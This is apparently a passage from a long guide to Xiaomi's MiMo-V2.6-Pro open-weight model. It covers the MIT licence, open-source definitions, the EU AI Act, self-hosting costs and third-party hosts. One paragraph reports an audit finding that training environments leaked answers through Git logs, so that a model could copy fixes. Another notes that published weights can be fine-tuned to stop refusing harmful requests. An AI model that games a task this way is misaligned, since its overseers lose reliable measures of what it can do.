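| Sell | Charging for copies |

The rights listed in the licence are only examples, because it allows people to deal in the software "without restriction". It therefore also permits unlisted uses, such as training another model on Pro's output. Several makers of closed models forbid customers from using their models' output to train competing models.

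The MIT licence's only condition is that the copyright and permission notices accompany "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. It doesn't require people to publish their changes, whereas the GNU General Public License (GPL), another common software licence, requires anyone who distributes a modified program to offer its source code under the same terms.

In the last clause, Xiaomi provides the model "as is", with no warranty, and accepts no liability for damage. If Pro deletes a company's files, the company has no claim under the licence. Some countries limit such disclaimers, for example in cases of gross negligence. The disclaimer also doesn't protect the company from claims by its own customers, who never agreed to it.

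In April, Xiaomi described the same licence for V2.5 as allowing commercial use, further training and fine-tuning "without additional authorization".

The licence applies to the downloaded files, while Xiaomi's terms of service govern API access. The licence gives API customers no right to a particular price or to continued service.

### Three users

An insurer that fine-tunes Pro on old claims and uses the result only internally can keep the new weights secret and owes Xiaomi nothing. Privacy law still applies to the claims, and a fine-tuned model can memorise and repeat names or medical details. The risk grows if the insurer later shares the model.

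The MIT licence lets a hosting company sell access by the token and charge less than Xiaomi does. The company probably doesn't have to show its customers the copyright and permission notice, because they receive text rather than copies of the weights. If it installs the model in a client's data centre, it is distributing a copy and has to include the notice.

A developer who publishes a version of Pro tuned for Portuguese contracts must include Xiaomi's notice, but can put the changes under a different licence, even one that forbids commercial use. Anyone who dislikes those terms can use Xiaomi's original instead. A new model trained from scratch on Pro's output contains none of Pro's parameters, so the notice condition probably doesn't apply to it.

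### What Xiaomi published

On launch day, Xiaomi's V2.6 collection on Hugging Face contained three models: the versions of Pro and Flash trained with reinforcement learning, and MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, a distilled model (a small one trained to imitate a larger one). Xiaomi also published a technical report and, according to TechNode, resources for reinforcement learning research, including training environments (self-contained tasks on which a model practises). Franzen writes that Xiaomi is also opening up its training infrastructure.

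The release doesn't include the pretraining data. The launch-day collection also didn't include a V2.6 base model, which is the model after pretraining but before later training shapes its behaviour. Researchers often prefer a base model for their own experiments. Xiaomi published the V2.5 base weights under the MIT licence, and 新智元 reports that V2.6 keeps the same pretraining base, so those weights are a reasonable substitute.

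Xiaomi disclosed much more about reinforcement learning than about pretraining. According to 新智元, the technical report gives the mix of tasks as 68% programming, 13% visual design, 12% general agent work, 4% cybersecurity and 3% instruction following, drawn from 25 data sources.

Artificial Analysis and Franzen both list Pro's licence as MIT. Other models may have different terms, because each model on Hugging Face has its own page and licence label. The technical report is among Pro's files, so Pro's licence presumably covers it as documentation.

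The distilled model's licence terms need a separate check, because its name indicates that Xiaomi started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba's terms still apply to whatever the new model inherited. Alibaba has released many small Qwen models under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. If the base model is one of these, the combination would be easy to use.

Licensing is more complicated for the environments because some come from code changes on GitHub, and that code belongs to the people who wrote it. Xiaomi can license its own additions but can't replace a project's GPL terms with MIT. A company that redistributes the environments should therefore check the licence of each project inside them.

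The published V2.6 environments may also be faulty. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, write that two-thirds of them had leaks in their Git logs, the records of a project's past changes. If a task is to fix a bug and the log contains the later fix, a model can copy the answer. 新智元 reports that Xiaomi had cut off each project's history to prevent this. CMLKevin and Sun want to audit such environments for Chinese labs and give no method for their count, so the figure is uncertain. It is still a reason to inspect the files before using them, which the "as is" licence leaves to the user.

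### What the licence leaves unsettled

The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, whereas under Apache 2.0 each contributor grants users a licence to any of the contributor's patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. Users lose that licence if they sue anyone claiming that the software infringes a patent. Many lawyers think that MIT's permission to "use" and "sell" software implies a patent licence, but an implied right is less certain than a written one. Neither licence protects users against patents owned by other companies.

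The licence also has no trademark terms. A host can truthfully state that it runs MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but the licence doesn't give it the right to use Xiaomi's logo or suggest that Xiaomi endorses the service. A developer who changes the model substantially would be wise to rename it.

Training data is probably the larger legal risk. Xiaomi gives no assurance that it had the right to use the text, images and sound it trained the model on. Some makers of closed models promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but users of Xiaomi's free weights would have to defend themselves.

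Courts disagree about how far that risk extends to people who merely hold a copy of a model. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that the weights of an image generator weren't an infringing copy, because they didn't store the images used in training. A week later a Munich court decided, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies inside the model. By that reasoning, if Pro has memorised protected text, a company with Pro's weights on a German server could be holding unauthorised copies. Both were first-instance decisions, open to appeal.

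It's also unclear whether copyright protects the weights. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, and training sets the parameter values automatically. Xiaomi's engineers chose the data, the design and the training method, but those choices may not amount to authorship of the weights.

If weights have no copyright, people don't need a copyright licence to copy them, and Xiaomi might be unable to enforce the notice condition. That would matter little for Pro, whose licence imposes so few conditions, but much more for a model whose licence restricts who may use it and for what.

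### Is it open source?

Dotson and TechNode both describe the V2.6 release as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has approved software licences since the 1990s, has approved the MIT licence. But software released under an approved licence is open source only if it also comes with its source code, the form in which programmers write and change it.

In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI. An open-source AI system must come with

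- its parameters
- the complete code used to train and run it
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third requirement was a compromise. Some critics wanted the data itself, but the OSI accepted a detailed description because privacy and copyright law often prevent publishing the data.

Pro meets the first requirement, and the reinforcement-learning code partly meets the second. A list of task types for the last stage of training falls well short of the third, because the model learned most of what it knows from 27 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which the list doesn't cover.

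Earlier MiMo models had similar gaps. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models component by component, lists public weights, a technical report and an OSI-approved licence for MiMo-V2-Flash, but no training code or datasheet describing the data. The release of reinforcement-learning code with V2.6 is therefore a step towards openness.

The best argument for the looser use of "open source" is that the weights are the form of the model people actually modify. Programmers need source code because compiled programs are hard to change, but a developer who wants to change Pro would normally fine-tune the weights, which requires neither the original data nor the money to repeat pretraining. The licence lets developers do this freely.

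But fine-tuning a model doesn't explain why it behaves as it does. Researchers can't tell from the weights whether Pro saw a benchmark's answers during training, or whether someone planted harmful examples in its data. Independent researchers also can't repeat the training to check Xiaomi's account of it. Being able to make these checks is among the main benefits of open source, so it is misleading to call the model open source, even though the MIT licence is an open source licence.

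### Licences of other open-weight models

Artificial Analysis uses the label "Commercial Use Restricted" for open-weight models whose licences put conditions on commercial use. These conditions can be mild or severe, as the table shows. The table covers models from 2025, and developers sometimes change their terms between versions.

| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MIT | Keep the notice |
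| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Keep the notice |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Display the name "Kimi K2" in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 Community License | Get Meta's permission if the company had more than 700 million monthly users at release; display "Built with Llama"; follow Meta's list of banned uses |

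Kimi K2's threshold affects few companies, and those can comply by adding a line of text to the screen. Meta's threshold is more restrictive because Meta can refuse permission to companies above it. Its licence also grants no rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models to companies based in the European Union, although they can use products that others build with those models.

Pro's licence is therefore as permissive as any in the table. For a small company, the main practical difference is with Llama, whose rules it would have to monitor and pass on to its customers. A large company with patent worries might prefer Apache 2.0. Anyone choosing Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro should read that version's licence, since the K2 terms may not apply.

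### No rules on use, and no recall

Unlike Meta's licence, the MIT licence has no list of banned uses. Someone who runs the weights privately doesn't break the licence by using them to write malware, though criminal law still applies and companies that host the model can set their own rules.

Supporters of permissive licences see the lack of usage restrictions as a strength. The Open Source Initiative's rules for software licences have long forbidden restrictions on fields of work, partly because a shared program becomes hard to use if each contributor can ban something different. Usage rules are also hard to enforce against people who run a model on their own machines. Criminals will ignore such rules, which may still deter cautious security researchers from legitimate work that resembles a banned use.

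The concern about misuse comes more from publishing the weights than from the text of the licence. A company that offers a model only through an API can monitor requests, close accounts and improve its safeguards. With published weights, a user can fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests, often for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

Pro's training included cybersecurity, for example, and those skills can help a maintainer repair a program or an attacker break into it. About 4% of its reinforcement-learning tasks were in this area, or some 30,000 attempts if the share applies evenly to all 750,000. According to 新智元, the tasks used real vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that searches open-source software for flaws, and Xiaomi scored the model on whether it matched the type of flaw and the location of the crash.

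The danger Pro adds depends on what was already available. At launch it scored only one or two points higher on the Intelligence Index than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so withholding it would have denied attackers little general ability, though the Index doesn't measure hacking skill directly. But every developer can make this argument about the next small improvement, and the improvements add up. Each release also helps defenders, particularly those who can't send confidential code to an outside company. An attacker may need only one flaw, however, while defenders have to find and repair flaws across a whole system.

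Publication is permanent in practice, because even a valid withdrawal of the licence wouldn't delete the copies on other people's machines. The MIT licence has no end date and no clause that lets Xiaomi withdraw it. However, it doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", which Apache 2.0 uses for its copyright and patent grants, so lawyers can argue about whether a withdrawal would be valid.

Xiaomi can choose stricter terms for future models, but not for the copies of Pro already in circulation. That permanence protects ordinary users. When Xiaomi shut off the V2.5 models on its API in October, anyone with the weights could keep running them. But if someone later discovers a dangerous capability in Pro, Xiaomi can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch.

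### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market, even if the companies are based elsewhere. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of these duties, and its test for open source is looser than the OSI's. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. The provider doesn't have to publish the training data or code.

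Pro appears to qualify. The Act's introductory text excludes models that a provider charges for, but Xiaomi's paid API probably doesn't disqualify Pro, since anyone can download the same model for free.

Xiaomi would then not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, supply similar documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It would still need a policy for following EU copyright law and a public summary of its training content. Such a summary would provide some of the missing information about Pro's data, but neither TechNode's list of released material nor the Hugging Face collection includes one.

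The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Providers of these models must do all of the above and also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token, four more than running the model takes, because training also involves working out how to adjust the parameters. Xiaomi trained V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*, which gives

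6 × (42 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations.

That is 68% of the threshold. Reinforcement learning barely changes the total. Xiaomi reports 2.7 to 3.7 billion training tokens in each of Pro's 30 steps, or roughly 100 billion altogether. Generating and training on those tokens would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than half a percent of the pretraining figure.

Pro is probably below the threshold, but the margin is too small to be sure. The true total would have to be 47% higher than the estimate to cross it, which means about 13 trillion more tokens at 42 billion active parameters. Xiaomi may have trained the model further on images, sound and video between V2.5's pretraining and V2.6's reinforcement learning, and it has not published a total for V2.6. The formula also leaves out some attention computation, and the Act counts computation used to generate synthetic training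 data.

A model below the threshold can still lose the exemption if the European Commission designates it as a systemic risk, taking into account its abilities, parameter count and how many businesses in the EU use it. The provider of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

Companies that fine-tune Pro are unlikely to take on a model provider's duties under the EU AI Act. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, they generally take on those duties only if fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For Pro, that would mean fine-tuning on about 9 trillion tokens. The Act's separate rules for particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants, apply whatever the model's licence.

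## When does it pay to run the weights oneself or use another host?

For most customers, running MiMo-V2.6-Pro themselves costs more than using Xiaomi's API. The weights are free to download, but the model needs a server with at least eight data-centre GPUs, which costs the same whether it handles one request an hour or thousands. Customers have better reasons to leave Xiaomi's API if they must follow rules about data, need to customise the model, or need to stay on one version.

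### How much memory it takes

Pro's 1.02 trillion parameters would fill about 1.02 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 0.51 terabytes at 4 bits. The download is probably closer to 0.51 terabytes, because Hugging Face lists Pro at 524 billion parameters, about half the full number.

Each token uses 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, or 1/48 of them. If *E* is the number of parameters in experts and *D* the number everywhere else, both in billions, then

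*E* + *D* = 1,020 and *E*/48 + *D* = 42,

which gives about 999 billion in experts and 21 billion elsewhere. If each stored byte holds two 4-bit expert parameters, the files have 999/2 + 21 ≈ 521 billion entries, close to the 524 billion listed. The same sum for Flash gives 158 billion, and Xiaomi's Hugging Face collection lists 159 billion. Rounding and the small image and sound encoders could account for the rest.

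Xiaomi's technical report on V2.6 supports this reading. Xiaomi trained the model to work with experts in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 and used the same format to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. MXFP4 also stores a scaling factor for every 32 parameters, and the 21 billion parameters outside the experts stay at higher precision, so the weights should take up about 0.56 terabytes.

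The table shows how much memory an eight-GPU server has left after loading the weights.

| Eight GPUs | Total memory | Left with 8-bit weights | Left with 4-bit experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.64 TB | too small | 0.08 TB |
| H200 | 1.13 TB | 0.11 TB | 0.57 TB |
| B200 | 1.54 TB | 0.52 TB | 0.98 TB |
| B300 | 2.30 TB | 1.28 TB | 1.74 TB |

The remaining memory holds the KV cache and the server's working data. V2.6-Pro has the same attention layers as V2.5-Pro, so a 300,000-token prompt still needs 15.4 gigabytes of cache. If a B200 server sets aside 80% of its memory for weights and cache, it can hold about 13 such prompts with 8-bit weights, or 43 with 4-bit experts.

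### The recommended setup

Xiaomi's model card for V2.5-Pro, in Dell's copy, recommends SGLang and refers readers to SGLang's own instructions. SGLang's guide lists one server with eight B200 GPUs as a tested configuration. The main steps are:

1. Install the SGLang package built for this model and type of GPU. The guide warns that the standard package won't load the model.
2. Split every layer across the eight GPUs, so that they all work on each token together.
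3. Reserve 80% of GPU memory for weights and cache, with only a small share of the cache for the sliding-window layers.
4. Turn on speculative decoding, which typically makes generation two to three times as fast.

For H100 or H200 GPUs, SGLang suggested two servers with eight GPUs each, but hadn't tested that setup. The recipe for vLLM, a competing program, uses one server with eight H200s, which would be a tight fit for 8-bit weights, as the table shows. Vultr's *How to Deploy MiMo V2.5 Pro on NVIDIA GPUs* has a vLLM command for eight B200s.

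Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-FP4-DFlash* gives a recipe for the 4-bit version of V2.5-Pro that uses 16 GPUs and limits requests to 65,536 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can handle. The extra GPUs leave room for more simultaneous users. A self-hoster can raise the limit by using more memory.

These recipes are a starting point for V2.6-Pro, but they may not work unchanged. The new version adds image, sound and video input and has a different draft model for speculative decoding, so it needs software that supports both.

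### The break-even point

Rental prices depend on the GPU, the provider and the length of the contract. This example assumes that an eight-GPU server costs $24 an hour, or $3 per GPU. The work needed to break even rises in proportion to the price, so at $48 an hour the server would have to do twice as much.

At Xiaomi's output price of $0.87 per million tokens, $24 buys 27.6 million output tokens. To match that, the server would have to generate about 7,700 tokens per second for the whole hour.

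This overstates the target because API customers also pay for input. The 50-call agent session costs $0.107 on Xiaomi's API with caching, so $24 buys about 225 sessions. Running 225 sessions an hour requires generating 3,100 output tokens per second while processing 7,400 new input tokens per second and reusing stored results for the rest of the input.

| Work | Xiaomi's price | Hourly work worth $24 | Output tokens per second |
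|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | $0.87 per million tokens | 27.6 million tokens | 7,700 |
| Agent sessions with caching | $0.107 per session | 225 sessions | 3,100 |
| Output only, Batch API | $0.435 per million tokens | 55.2 million tokens | 15,300 |

The last row matters because jobs that can wait are the easiest way to keep a server busy overnight. But Xiaomi's Batch API runs them at half price, so a self-hosted server must do twice as much work to break even.

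Running the weights oneself avoids Xiaomi's fee for rereading a cached prompt, but the fee is so low that this saves only about a cent per session.

### What a server can actually do

SGLang's guide still lists its speed tests for V2.5-Pro as pending, but it has results for the smaller V2.5, which uses 15 billion parameters per token compared with V2.5-Pro's 42 billion. Running V2.5 with up to 100 requests at a time, eight H200s processed 3,464 input tokens and generated 2,244 output tokens per second.

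If Pro ran as fast as this smaller model, an hour of that traffic would cost about $12.50 at Pro's API prices with no cache hits, roughly half the rent in the example. At the prices of Flash, V2.5's successor, the same traffic would cost $4.

A specialist could do much better. The test used short requests, averaging about 300 input and 200 output tokens, and older GPUs than the B200. Output speed was also less than a fifth of what the GPUs' memory bandwidth would allow for that many requests, so there was room for tuning. Still, a company installing the model for the first time is more likely to get results like SGLang's than like those of a host with a team of engineers.

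Part of the gap comes from the work Xiaomi put into its own servers. For example, long requests with little new text were waiting behind others that needed far more computation. Xiaomi began to favour requests with fewer uncached tokens, and the 90th-percentile wait for long requests fell by about 30%. Self-hosters no longer have to build everything themselves, since the main open-source programs now store the sliding-window cache in a similar way to Xiaomi.

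Draft lengths need tuning too, because longer drafts take more work to check. In V2.6's reinforcement learning, Xiaomi got about 6% more throughput from blocks of six tokens than from blocks of eight. The number of tokens accepted also depends on the type of text. V2.5-Pro accepted an average of 3.18 tokens per pass on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, about half as many as in web development.

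### Idle hours, staff and spare machines

Renting a server around the clock at $24 an hour costs about $17,500 a month. If 100 developers each ran 20 agent sessions a day for 21 working days, their 42,000 sessions would cost about $4,500 on Xiaomi's API, about a quarter of the rent.

The company would need about 390 such developers before the API bill matched the rent. But if they all worked the same eight hours, the server would have to generate 13,500 tokens per second, six times what SGLang measured with the smaller model. The company would therefore need several servers, most of them idle at night, which would raise the break-even point.

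Renting by the hour and switching the server off at night avoids some of this waste, if the provider has one free the next morning, but the other costs remain. An engineer who spends ten hours a week on the system at $60 an hour adds about $3.60 to the hourly cost of a server that runs all week. A company that can't tolerate outages also needs a second server, which doubles the rent.

That leaves three kinds of user who might save money. Hosting companies can combine traffic from many customers in different time zones. Some businesses process enough documents around the clock to fill a server, though they have to beat the Batch API's price. An organisation that already owns suitable GPUs and has no other use for them pays for little more than electricity and staff time.

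Running the weights oneself can more easily be cheaper than using UltraSpeed, which costs ten times as much as the standard API. A server needs to generate only 770 tokens per second to produce $24 of output an hour at UltraSpeed's price. But matching UltraSpeed's speed for each user requires special software as well as the 4-bit weights and the draft model, so someone who rents a server and runs the standard software shouldn't expect 500 tokens per second per request.

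### Other hosts

Customers who use a third-party host don't have to run servers, and the MIT licence lets any company host the model. The offers below are for V2.5-Pro because they are better documented than those for V2.6-Pro. The two models are the same size and should cost about the same to run, but buyers need to check each host's current list for V2.6-Pro.

The speeds and most of the prices are Artificial Analysis figures from late October, with reasoning turned off. The average price assumes the usual mix of tokens.

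| Host of V2.5-Pro | Average price per million tokens | Cache discount | Output tokens per second | Wait for first token | Longest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | $0.14 | not listed | not measured | not measured | 1.05 million tokens |
| Doubleword | $0.18 | 98% or 99% | not measured | not measured | 1.05 million tokens |
| DeepInfra | $0.25 | not listed | 47 | 1.3 seconds | 65,500 tokens |
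| Zyphra | $0.51 | 80% at launch | 53 | 1.0 second | 1.05 million tokens |

DeepInfra and Zyphra generate text about as fast as Xiaomi's V2.6-Pro service but start responding sooner. Xiaomi's service took 3.45 seconds to start responding in September, and switching to either host would save about two minutes over a 50-call session.

Doubleword gives its cache price both as $0.01 and as a hundredth of the input price, which would be $0.0044. The 50-call session would cost $0.13 at the first price and $0.11 at the second. Doubleword also has a tier between immediate answers and overnight batches that costs $0.33 for input and $0.65 for output.

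Zyphra's launch announcement, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro now available on Zyphra Cloud!*, gave prices of $1 for input, $3 for output and $0.20 for cached input, the same as Xiaomi's before the May cut. At these prices, the session would cost $0.93. The launch prices imply an average of $0.64, so Zyphra had probably lowered at least one of them by October. Zyphra runs the model on AMD's MI355X chips instead of Nvidia's.

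DeepInfra couldn't finish the session because the prompt grows by 2,000 tokens per call and would pass the host's limit on the 24th call.

GMI, DeepInfra and Zyphra are based in the United States and Doubleword in Britain. But a host may rent servers elsewhere, so a customer with rules about location needs the host to confirm the server region in writing.

### Why the same weights can behave differently

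Hosts can change the precision of the weights. Xiaomi compared V2.5-Pro in 8-bit form with a version that has 4-bit experts:

| Test | 8-bit | 4-bit experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 63.8 | 67.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.9 | 77.4 |

The 4-bit version scored higher on two tests and lower on three, so the change did no clear harm, but Xiaomi had trained the model for the format. FriendliAI lists another 4-bit build of V2.5-Pro, made by converting the finished 8-bit weights. That build also rounds the activations, the intermediate values that pass through the experts, to 4 bits. Both builds use MXFP4, so a customer can't tell from the format's name alone how close a host's model is to Xiaomi's.

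Context limits can worsen answers as well as cause errors. If an application drops old messages to stay under 65,500 tokens, the model may lose an instruction from the start of the job and do worse than it would on a host that accepts the whole history.

Caching normally affects only cost and waiting time, but a faulty cache can also corrupt answers. Xiaomi warns that if a server checks only whether two prompts have the same text, it may report a match after deleting the sliding-window data the model needs. The model would then read invalid or overwritten values. Xiaomi's software also checks that this data is still valid.

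Tool use also depends on a parser, software that turns the model's text into a command. Vultr's recipe selects parsers made for MiMo. With the wrong parser, a correct request to run a test might reach the agent as ordinary text, and the agent would not run the test.

A buyer can find most of these problems by running the same 50 or 100 real tasks on each host, with the same reasoning settings and several attempts per task. If a broker such as OpenRouter routes the requests, each test run should be restricted to a single host. Otherwise the results may mix several versions of the service, and switching hosts mid-session would also lose the cache.

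### Where the data goes

Some organisations can't send data to servers in China, whatever the price. EU law requires extra safeguards before a company sends personal data from the EU to a country whose protections the EU hasn't recognised as adequate, such as China. In 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because TikTok hadn't shown that European users' data was properly protected when staff in China could access it.

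Before sending confidential material to Xiaomi's API, a customer should check in the contract which Xiaomi company is responsible, where the servers are, how long Xiaomi keeps prompts and answers, and whether it may use them for training. The same questions apply to the cache, which stores results derived from the customer's text and may keep them for hours.

Other hosts set their own terms on the same points. A company can keep its data entirely in-house only by running the model on its own machines.

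Running the weights locally doesn't by itself send anything to Xiaomi. However, both Xiaomi's and Vultr's commands include a setting that lets the server run code supplied with the model files. A cautious company would review that code, keep a fixed copy of it and block the server's internet access.

### Rate limits

Xiaomi limits each account to 100 requests and 10 million tokens per minute on V2.6-Pro, according to its rate-limit page, updated on 23 October. All of an account's API keys share this limit, so creating more keys doesn't raise it. When Xiaomi's servers are busy, customers may also get slow replies or an error message with an instruction to retry.

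Requests in the 50-call session average 70,000 tokens, so 100 of them use 7 million tokens and reach the request limit before the token limit. If requests averaged more than 100,000 tokens, they would reach the token limit first, assuming cached tokens count towards it.

Xiaomi's standard request limit allows 120 of these sessions an hour, which cost about $13 in total. Self-hosting on a server that costs $24 an hour saves money only above 225 sessions an hour. Anyone with enough agent traffic to justify self-hosting would therefore exceed Xiaomi's limit first, and would have to negotiate a higher one or spread the work across hosts.

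A self-hosted server has no official limit, but it has a physical one. When too many requests arrive, they wait in a queue.

### Fine-tuning

A company that wants to train Pro on its own examples needs access to the weights. Conventional training of every parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. Pro would need about 16 terabytes, the memory of more than 80 B200 GPUs. LoRA needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

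Starting with a smaller model may be better. Xiaomi made its 9-billion-parameter model by training Qwen3.5-9B on data that MiMo generated. This training raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, from 32.0 to 44.6, and the score on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, from 5.0% to 30.3%. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 18 gigabytes, so it can run on a single GPU. A firm with one narrow, repetitive task could train this model further and avoid using a large server.

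### Keeping a version

The retirement of V2.5 shows how little control API customers have over the model they use. Xiaomi officially shut down V2.5 on 21 October, only six months after releasing it. TechNode reports that Xiaomi had already begun redirecting requests on 14 October, sending those for V2.5-Pro to V2.6-Pro and those for V2.5 to V2.6-Flash.

A program that still requested V2.5-Pro by name would have kept working, but on V2.6-Pro. Because V2.6-Pro costs more per task, some customers' bills may have more than doubled without any change on their part.

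Switching to the stronger model was worthwhile for many users, but it was a problem for anyone who needed repeatable results, such as a researcher halfway through an experiment or a company that had tested and approved one version for handling insurance claims.

Those users may not have needed their own servers, because on 26 October, five days after the shutdown, Artificial Analysis still listed V2.5-Pro at GMI, DeepInfra and Zyphra. These hosts can drop the model too, so the safest plan is to store a copy of the weights and rent a server if the last host drops it. Storing half a terabyte or a terabyte of files costs very little compared with running the model.

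### Which option to choose

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, no rule against Xiaomi's servers | Xiaomi's API, with the Batch API for work that can wait |
| Data can't go to China | A host elsewhere that confirms its region and data terms in writing |
| Data can't leave the company | Own server with eight H200s or better |
| One version must stay available | A host that still offers it, plus a stored copy of the weights |
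| The model needs fine-tuning | The 9B model or Flash first, then Pro on rented servers |
| More than 100 requests per minute | A higher limit from Xiaomi, or several hosts |
| Enough work to fill a server day and night, or suitable GPUs standing idle | A trial of self-hosting, with measured throughput before any long contract |
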